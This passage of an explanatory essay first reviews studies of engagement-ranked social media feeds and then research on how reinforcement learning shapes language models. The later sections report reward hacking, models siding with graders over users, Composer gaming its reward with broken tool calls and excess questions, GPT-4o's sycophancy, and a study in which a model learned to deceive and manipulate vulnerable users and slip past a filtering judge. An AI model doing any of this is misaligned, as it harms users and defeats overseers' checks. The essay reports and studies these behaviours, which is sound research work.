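In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten types of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts a user follows. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from each feed and asked the user about every tweet.

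The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users rated these tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. The algorithm's designed objective counted engagement, not what users said they wanted, which can explain this mismatch without a secondary pressure. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced anger, but it reduced hostility mainly by showing fewer tweets from the other political side.

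In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to more partisan videos than they would otherwise watch. They built bots that copied the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three each chose from YouTube's recommendations in a different way.

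The bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average. The difference was small for centrists and largest for people who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 moderate videos, whether the earlier history contained 30 videos or 120. A few far-right recommendations remained on the homepage even after 90 moderate videos.

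This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations weren't pushing most viewers to extremes at the time of the study, after the company changed its algorithm in 2019. But bots have no tastes, so the study couldn't test whether recommendations change what people want to watch. The people whose histories the bots copied had also already used YouTube, so earlier recommendations may have shaped what the study counts as their own preferences.

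The largest trials of chronological feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with around 40,000 volunteers according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, found that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. After three months, their political attitudes had not changed significantly.

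In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among users who had previously chosen the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on their views.

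Two other experiments changed the ranking without removing it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people in a ten-day study. The first three days were a baseline. The extension then moved posts with strong signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down some participants' feeds, cutting their exposure to these posts by 91%. Their feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Other participants saw more of these posts, and their feelings cooled by about 2.5 degrees. Neither change to the feed significantly affected time spent, reposts or likes.

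In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Five alternative rankings promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news for up to six months. On average, they reduced polarisation, narrowing the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

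### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different outcomes. Neither switch on X significantly changed party loyalty or hostility between parties, which matches the results of the Facebook and Instagram trials. The views that did change were about current events and policy priorities, where opinions may be less fixed.

The accounts that people follow may explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off did not. On X, users who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues could record feeds for a smaller group, in which the chronological feeds of users who had switched contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. People who leave the algorithm after years of use keep the accounts it led them to follow, so a trial that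 only switches it off can miss its earlier influence. The asymmetry may also arise because the minority of participants who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand (24%) respond differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but differences in personality could still explain it.

Users' own choices account for much of what they see, as the YouTube bots showed. But if recommendations influence those choices, a study that treats the choices as independent of the recommendations will attribute some of the loop's effect to the user. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own comparison, because Twitter's algorithm had already influenced which accounts people followed and therefore what their chronological feeds contained.

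A trial of a few weeks could also give a different answer depending on when it took place. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to chronological feeds, using past retweets to work out which posts people would have seen. The switch increased engagement in about a third of the months.

Longer trials would solve only part of the problem. The six-month experiment did not find a larger effect than the ten-day one, so there is no sign that the effect on an individual keeps compounding, though the two studies changed feeds in different ways. Neither could detect changes in what people post, because creators have almost no reason to adapt when only a few thousand people see a different ranking. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, journalists, politicians and other creators would have a reason to adapt,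 and their new posts would reach even people with chronological feeds. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects for this reason, but their experiment could not test it.

Of the three senses of "matters more", the field evidence best supports the claim that a loop can settle what the objective leaves open. An engagement objective does not specify a feed's politics, and Piccardi and colleagues removed most of the hostile posts from people's feeds without a measurable loss of engagement. On X, the accounts that users had started following through the algorithmic feed then helped determine the politics of what they saw. This support is indirect, because no trial kept the engagement ranking and blocked only its influence on whom people follow. No trial ran long enough to show how much of the change in feeds over several years comes from such loops. These trials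 show no sign of a loop overriding the objective. The algorithmic feed raised engagement on X, and people who left it on Facebook and Instagram spent less time on those platforms, as expected if a ranking designed for engagement is working.

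## Why do traits spread in training that nobody meant to reward?

Ranking by engagement changed the politics of people's feeds on X, although politics was not part of the objective. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect on a language model before anyone uses it. A grader may check only whether a maths answer is right, but every answer also has a length, a tone, a vocabulary and a way of reasoning. When the algorithm makes a high-scoring answer more likely, it makes these traits more likely too, so the designed objective puts pressure on behaviour it does not describe.

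A trait's rate is the share of a model's answers to a given set of prompts that have the trait. Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD) is a mathematical framework for the training pressures that change these rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and verified it in experiments across different reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. Arguments about which traits training favours have mostly been qualitative, and the framework is meant to replace them with quantities that people can measure and compare.

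### How a reward reaches traits it does not measure

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common if answers with that trait tend to score higher. Suppose a model double-checks its working in 20% of its answers to a maths problem. Those answers are right 60% of the time and the others 50%, so the average is 52%. The algorithm compares each answer with the average for the same prompt. Answers with double-checking score 8 percentage points above that average and the rest score 2 points below, on average, so the next version of the model double-checks more often, even though the grader never looked for double-checking.

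Training can also reinforce a trait that does nothing to raise the score. If a model tends to write "let us" in its more careful answers, and careful answers score higher, the phrase will spread along with the care. To find out whether a trait raises scores or only accompanies high ones, a developer can force it into some answers, keep it out of others and compare the scores.

The trait has to accompany success among answers to the same prompt, though, and an overall correlation can be misleading. Suppose a model jokes in half of its answers to easy questions, which it gets right 90% of the time, and in a tenth of its answers to hard questions, which it gets right 30% of the time. With equal numbers of each, 80% of the joking answers are right, compared with 51% of the serious ones. But if joking makes no difference to the score on any given question, an algorithm that compares answers to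 the same question does not favour jokes on average.

Traits can also spread from one task to another, because a network uses many of the same weights for both. The equation from Reflection AI covered a single pool of answers. With several tasks and equal amounts of training on each, a simple extension is:

change in log-odds on task i = η × sum over all tasks j of [C(i,j) × p(j) × (1 − p(j)) × g(j)]

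Here p(j) is the trait's rate on task j, and g(j) is the average reward of answers with the trait minus that of answers without it. The transfer, C(i,j), is how far a change learned on task j carries over to task i, where 1 means completely, and η is the step size. The term for j = i is direct selection on task i, and the other terms are spillover from other tasks.

Suppose a model uses jargon in 20% of its answers on both coding and chat tasks. In coding, answers with jargon earn 0.1 more reward than those without, which pushes the model towards jargon by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. In chat they earn 0.05 less, a push of −0.008. If a quarter of the coding push carries over to chat, the total there is −0.008 + 0.004 = −0.004, and jargon declines. If three-quarters carries over, the total is +0.004 and jargon spreads in chat, although a developer who looked only at the chat reward would expect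 it to decline. If each training step added 0.004 to the log-odds of jargon, 100 steps would raise its share of chat answers from 20% to 27%.

In experiments, rewarded traits have carried over between domains, though how far depends on the model. OpenAI had found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's results on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, training it for 100 steps with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. The traits improved in domains left out of training, and so did results on alignment benchmarks. The effects were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training examples were not good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve. The experiment rewarded these traits deliberately, so it shows that traits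 can transfer but does not show that unwanted traits spread in the same way.

A trait that the reward ignores on every task stays open to any other pressure, as it does with a single pool of answers.

### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

A model can earn a high reward without knowing what reward is. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training task. A reward-seeking model instead works out what its grader probably rewards and acts on that. This strategy is useful wherever there is a grader, unlike a trick that helps with only one kind of database query. TSD predicts that making training more varied without using more compute favours strategies that work across environments (training tasks, each with its own way of scoring), including reward-seeking.

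A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Divide a fixed amount of training equally among N environments, and let c be the fraction of each improvement that carries over from one environment to another. The learning that reaches any one environment, relative to spending all the training there, is

(1 + (N − 1)c) ÷ N

The table compares a general strategy, with a c of 0.9, and a local skill, with a c of 0.05.

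| Number of environments | General strategy | Local skill | General ÷ local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 15 |

Variety in the training tasks barely slows the learning of a general strategy such as reward-seeking, but it gives each task-specific skill less practice. Reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more reward than relying on those skills. Because the skills improve more slowly when tasks vary, reward-seeking keeps its advantage for longer, and training continues to select for it.

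*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, was a forerunner of the framework. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that do not, and gives each kind its own average score. Training can change both scores as well as the share of reward-seeking attempts. TSD's prediction holds compute fixed, whereas the toy model lets training run until nothing changes. If reward-seeking starts out with better scores and carries over well between environments, it takes over once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, and *Physics of RL* finds that this relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments gave the same general pattern.

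The toy model assumes much of what it is meant to explain, including that reward-seeking helps at first. It also treats reward-seeking as a single quantity and adds up the transfers between environments. One reader of the post objected that arithmetic probably transfers well too, and it has nothing to do with seeking reward. The objection also applies to the newer prediction, because varied training should favour anything general, and most of what is general is what developers want. The worrying case is when guessing what the grader will score highly earns more reward than doing the task, and whether that happens depends on how good the graders are.

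### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model seeks reward, because the answer a grader rewards is usually the one the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated pleasing the grader from pleasing the user by changing what a model believed. They wrote imitation research papers, news articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of Python code while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second on a matching set with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same coding tasks.

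One pair of styles was list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list, and for-loops, a longer one. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

The gap is the difference between how often a model writes comprehensions when it thinks the grader likes them and how often it does when it thinks the grader doesn't. In both cases the other party, here the user, wants the opposite of what the grader wants. A model that writes comprehensions 90% of the time whatever it believes has a gap of zero. If it writes them 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 points. If it follows the user instead, the gap is negative. A single set of documents could not distinguish these cases, because a model that has read a lot about comprehensions may write more of them for that reason alone.

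Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On three style choices, the gap grew from the early versions to the late ones, and the models often followed the grader even against users or developers. The gaps stayed near zero when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, so the models had not become more obedient in general. They had moved towards siding with the grader, although nobody had written that into the objective.

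The same thing happened with honesty. Some documents described graders that reward finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demand honesty, and others described the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The early version of the model behaved similarly under both beliefs, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on which one it had learned. The late version might therefore keep a promise only because it thought graders would reward it for doing so.

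To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to flatter a known party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to flatter. The researchers also tested a version of the model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. That version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training on specific hacks had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in general, at least on this choice of coding style.

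Reward hacking does not always spread this way. Redwood also trained a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, to hack, and it changed much less. This matched Redwood's view that the model had absorbed the habit only weakly. A model can learn to mark difficult software tests as "skip" without reasoning about the grader, and that habit may not spread to other tasks. In the equation above, such a hack has a high reward on its own task and little transfer to others.

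The o3 result also has limits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the increase on some coding and alignment tasks but not all, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that the released o3 went through. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. The amount or variety of training might explain why the results differ, which would fit TSD's prediction, but neither experiment varied either factor on its own. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader, but much weaker evidence that it usually does.

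### When a model's reasoning stops looking like ordinary language

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check of the final answer often supplies the whole reward, and the wording of the reasoning then earns nothing. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, asked how far that wording could move away from human language. They defined language drift as an average over prompts of

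sum over all texts of h × ln(h ÷ m)

where h is the probability that a person would write a given text (reasoning and answer together) and m is the probability that the model would. Suppose there are only two ways to write something, and people choose the first 10% of the time. If the model chooses it 1% of the time, the drift is about 0.14. If it does so once in a million times, the drift is about 1.06, and it keeps growing without limit as m approaches zero.

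Training on correct answers alone provably sets no upper bound on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human writing. The expected reward is the total probability of reaching the right answer by any reasoning, so a model can swap plain reasoning for strange reasoning without reducing its reward, as long as its answers stay correct. Supervised fine-tuning does set a bound, because the model has to imitate the reasoning in the examples as well as the answers, and its loss would rise if it gave that reasoning a very low probability. The bound may still be large, and if the examples are unlike human writing, the model will learn to be unlike it too.

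A further theorem holds that any cap on language drift also caps the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and performance, but the theorem doesn't establish this. To get the highest possible reward, a model must put all its probability on the most likely right answer and never give the other answers that people sometimes give. That alone makes the drift infinite, even if all the reasoning is clear. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift. They argue that if a model's reasoning looks human but leads to correct answers on problems people usually get wrong, the meaning of that reasoning must have changed. But a model could also use more often the good reasoning that people produce only rarely, which would count as drift by their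 definition and still be readable.

The theorems also don't imply that language drift will happen. Other research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller expect drift mainly when a task is new to the model, so that it has to discover a way of solving it rather than use one it already has. They tested this on three small models with a set of school-level maths problems. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning, using different random seeds, for 30 runs in all. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed other models the first tenth of it, then the first two-tenths and so on, and asked them to guess the answer. A negative score in the table means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

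| Starting model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Readability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Accuracy before training counts an answer as correct even if the model then went on to write new questions, as these models tended to do. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain under the official scoring came from learning to stop after answering. Its reasoning was about as readable after reinforcement training as after fine-tuning. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow. One reinforcement-trained Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. The differences were much the same when versions with similar accuracy were compared. The results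 fit the hypothesis, but they cover only three models and one set of problems, so other differences between Qwen and the other two models could also explain them.

Strange language is common in larger systems. Sullivan and Koller reprint reasoning from an evaluation of GPT-5 that contains the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, mixed English with Chinese. A penalty on mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but reduced its performance. In another study, deleting the illegible passages from models' reasoning made their results considerably worse, so these passages contributed to the results. Users see milder cases, and people have built tools that translate the house style of Anthropic's Claude models, turning "Merge is owner-gated" into "Only owners can merge". These models all went through several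 kinds of training, and nobody has traced each habit to the kind that caused it.

Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement-learning runs followed each other's reasoning less well than the fine-tuned models followed one another's. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run developed its own habits, but reasoning that is hard for every reader would give the same result. If they are right, language drift is also largely drift in the stricter sense, because the reward does not determine the wording and chance settles it differently in each run.

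### Starting tendencies and early luck

Pretraining and fine-tuning matter as well as selection during reinforcement learning, because they largely determine which behaviours a model tries and therefore, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues, which ones are evaluated for reward.

A model's starting probabilities can matter even among behaviours it already shows. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. Suppose the model solves a task with jargon 30% of the time, solves it in plain words 20% of the time and fails otherwise. A correct answer earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and both kinds of success have an advantage, or reward above the average, of 0.5. Each action's score changes by its advantage multiplied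 by its probability. With a step size of 1, the score for jargon rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the score for plain words rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The ratio of their probabilities therefore grows by about 5% in the first step, from 1.50 to 1.58, although both earn the same reward.

If the steps are small and sampling luck plays no part, the share of correct answers that contain jargon rises from 60% to about 83% by the time failures have fallen to 1%. If training only picked and copied outputs, the share would stay at 60%. Geodesic warns that the effect depends on how the toy model represents its choices, and does not claim that large language models behave this way.

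When two behaviours earn different rewards, the model's starting point mostly affects how long the higher-reward behaviour takes to become dominant. Geodesic gives honest work an average reward of 0.8, because the model can properly solve only 80% of the tasks, and gives a hack that always works a reward of 1. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to work honestly, then switches to the hack with enough further training. A good starting point therefore protects the model for only a limited amount of training, and a developer who stops early may never see the switch.

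In another of Geodesic's simulations, two patterns of reasoning, one aligned with the developer's wishes and one not, lead to identical behaviour in training but different behaviour in new situations. Both earn the same reward, so whichever was more common at the start comes to dominate. The training curves look the same in every case. For such motives, pretraining matters more than selection by reward, unless one of the patterns also makes the model better at the task.

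Chance matters too, because an algorithm learns from a limited sample of answers. If the hack happens to appear in the first few steps, later training can reinforce it further. Geodesic's simulated runs diverged more when each update used fewer answers and made larger changes. In an informal experiment described in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. The model scored each of its answers from 0 to 9, and that score became the reward. The runs produced very different personalities, including a party loyalist, a universe-lover and one that called its own answer "a full Band 10/10".

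That set-up exaggerates the role of luck, because a model that chooses its own reward can change its standards as it learns. A fixed check on maths answers would push every run towards correct answers, leaving only the traits the check doesn't measure to chance. The trend in o3 could in principle be luck of this kind, since all the versions came from a single run. Repeating that run from the same starting model would show whether later versions again come to side with the grader, but retraining a large model is expensive.

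## What do models learn when users' reactions become the reward?

In most of the reinforcement learning described so far, an automatic check or another model supplied the reward. Companies can also base the reward on users' reactions, such as which answers get a thumbs-up or how programmers respond to a model's code. This feedback is free and comes from real tasks. But a reaction is a quick judgement, often from someone who can't check the answer, and training on it strengthens whatever behaviour tends to get a good reaction.

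### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates a released model by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI explained that the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

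Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they could still lead training to favour flattery, even though the main reward discouraged it. Suppose that flattery initially lowers an answer's total reward by 0.25, and that each of three changes shifts this figure by 0.1 in flattery's favour. With any one change, flattery still lowers the reward by 0.15 and training suppresses it, but with all three, flattery raises the reward by 0.05 and training makes it more common.

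OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version while others keep the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

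OpenAI has chosen between versions of ChatGPT partly by how often people came back to them. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), staff narrowed many candidate models down to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, then tried those on users. People preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, whereas OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem. In both accounts, the figures from users outweighed the testers' doubts.

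The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on each. A Wall Street Journal story reposted by Low (2025) quotes someone who worked on the model as saying that training on user feedback had given daily use a "'wow' bump". That August, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not measure success by time spent, but did look at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

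OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic, so the rollback removed only the latest increase in flattery. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before.

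OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear from the incident how much the ratings contributed. Much of the research has a similar problem. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that training on human preferences makes models more sycophantic is mostly observational, and often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

### Meta's experiments with live reactions

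*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's account. The researchers work at Meta, whose AI assistant lets people add a heart to an answer. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a separate model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, and used its prediction as a reward. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight this reward had. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

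| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
| Answers containing "bye", per million | 7,200 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The assistant learned to say goodbye more often, and the version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said it over and over, even in reply to gibberish. That version received about 280 more hearts per million answers and produced about 20,800 more goodbyes. Both versions trained for hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often.

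Since only the weight on hearts differed, the heart reward caused these changes. This is good evidence that users' reactions can determine behaviour that developers never specified, such as how often an assistant ends a conversation. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues found that answers likely to get hearts also tended to be helpful, so the fall may not mean that a secondary pressure overrode the rest of the objective, which is the strongest sense of "matters more". They attribute it to a limited training budget, since training for hearts leaves less of that budget for helpfulness. Safety scores also fell, and safety conflicted more directly with the heart reward because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one.

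A later Meta project found other ways in which reactions mislead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up rated wordy answers above clarifying questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions also varied with the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image generation, so the predictor could do well by recognising the type without judging the answer.

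Meta aimed to increase engagement in this project, and seven of the eight versions it released after launch did so in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12, which reduced engagement among active users by 2.9%. The reward model trained on users' conversations had preferred version 12's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but a reward model trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had learned to score well on one reward model without becoming more engaging. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

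They also stopped using predicted reactions as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Instead, they used the predictions to help rank candidate answers and trained the model to imitate the best ones. This weakens the pressure but doesn't remove it, because repeatedly selecting and imitating answers this way favours well-liked outputs, much as a reward does.

Correcting the reward may not be enough either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour answers containing them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to the trained model's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation.

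### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor usually trains Composer, its coding model, on simulated programming tasks. It can simulate a computer fairly accurately, but a programmer much less so. It therefore also trains Composer on real programmers' responses, releasing a tested update as often as every five hours.

Because the rounds are short, nearly all the data come from the version that the company is about to update. Older data would make training harder, and Jackson and colleagues warn that they would also make it more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still raises the reward. Each round needs a lot of data because the signal is noisy even when the data are fresh.

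In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits by the improved model were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. The improvements are modest, but code survival is a more demanding measure than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to work with the code. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the reward counted these user reactions. If it did, the test shows that training achieved its immediate target, which is weaker evidence that the code was better.

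Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The first was to produce broken tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, since Cursor discarded those examples. These calls became more common even though none of them earned a reward. To see how this can happen, suppose that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a proper attempt earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, so training makes proper attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 100%, other responses become more likely, including broken calls, which training never penalises. On a task that Composer completes 80% of the time, a proper attempt earns 0.6 on average, so training does not discourage attempts.

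Cursor fixed the discard rule by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, even an attempt that will probably fail is better than a broken call, with the rewards for success and failure unchanged.

The second trick came from the reward formula itself. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. Some of these questions are useful. If a good edit earned 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking would score higher on average only when an edit had less than an even chance of being good. But an unexplained quirk in Cursor's formula kept the incentive from shifting back towards editing, and Composer edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the formula.

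Composer asked too many questions, while the thumbs-up predictor at Meta would have led a model to ask too few. Both tendencies came from how each company counted responses in which the model had not yet done the work, rather than from how often people want a model to ask.

### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied more serious harms, using simulated users because experiments on real ones would have been costly and possibly unethical. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, which were also language models, and they rated its answers. The researchers then trained it to make answers like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and answers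 like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. They repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users described a problem such as drinking or anger and wanted support for something harmful they were tempted to do. In the second, the model tried to book tickets or restaurants, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. In the third, users asked whether to take up something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, they asked about politics in a way that revealed their own views.

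In the first experiments, the simulated users all rewarded harmful answers in some way, and the model was giving such answers within a few rounds. It supported users' worst impulses, left out the risks of bad choices, agreed with extreme political opinions and claimed to have made bookings that had failed. The starting model had done almost none of this, apart from giving some bad advice.

Most real people would not reward an answer that encourages them to drink, so Williams and colleagues next made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Each conversation included notes about the user's character. The model learned to give harmful answers to the gameable users and behave normally with everyone else. In one demonstration, two users sent the same message about losing their temper with staff and family. The model offered to help the user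 described as "independent" with the causes of the anger, but told the user described as "gullible" that other people were weak and to blame.

The equation for spillover between tasks helps to explain how such a small group can matter. Suppose that harmful answers are equally common at first with both kinds of user, and that they gain as much reward with a gameable user as they lose with anyone else. If a fraction c of what the model learns from ordinary users carries over to gameable ones, the pressure towards harming gameable users is proportional to

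0.02 − 0.98c

This is positive only if c is below about 2%, so the model has to tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. The notes on character made that easy. The opposing pressure also fades once the model has stopped giving ordinary users harmful answers, because little is left to penalise. In further tests where half the users were gameable, the model could also use subtle differences in their messages to tell the groups apart, though it made slightly more mistakes in some tests.

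Two attempts to prevent the harm had disappointing results. The researchers first mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. The model still learned to give harmful answers in the therapy conversations, but its scores improved on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Even without the safety examples, the model that harmed only 2% of users scored about the same as the original model on these tests.

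The second remedy was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from making them. After one failed search for film festival tickets, it suggested that watching several subtitled films might be tiring and that the user should try a shorter one first. The judge detected lies but often missed this kind of steering. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones.

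A judge that only discards conversations never counts the worst answers against the model, which is the same weakness as in Cursor's rule on broken tool calls. Williams and colleagues also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. This had some advantages, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere.

The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers and the model can identify them. It can't show how many real users do so, because the researchers told the simulated users how to react. Williams and colleagues point out that the cases best known at the time, in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do something very harmful, had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but such platforms offer companionship and may attract more vulnerable people regardless of how they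 train their models.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

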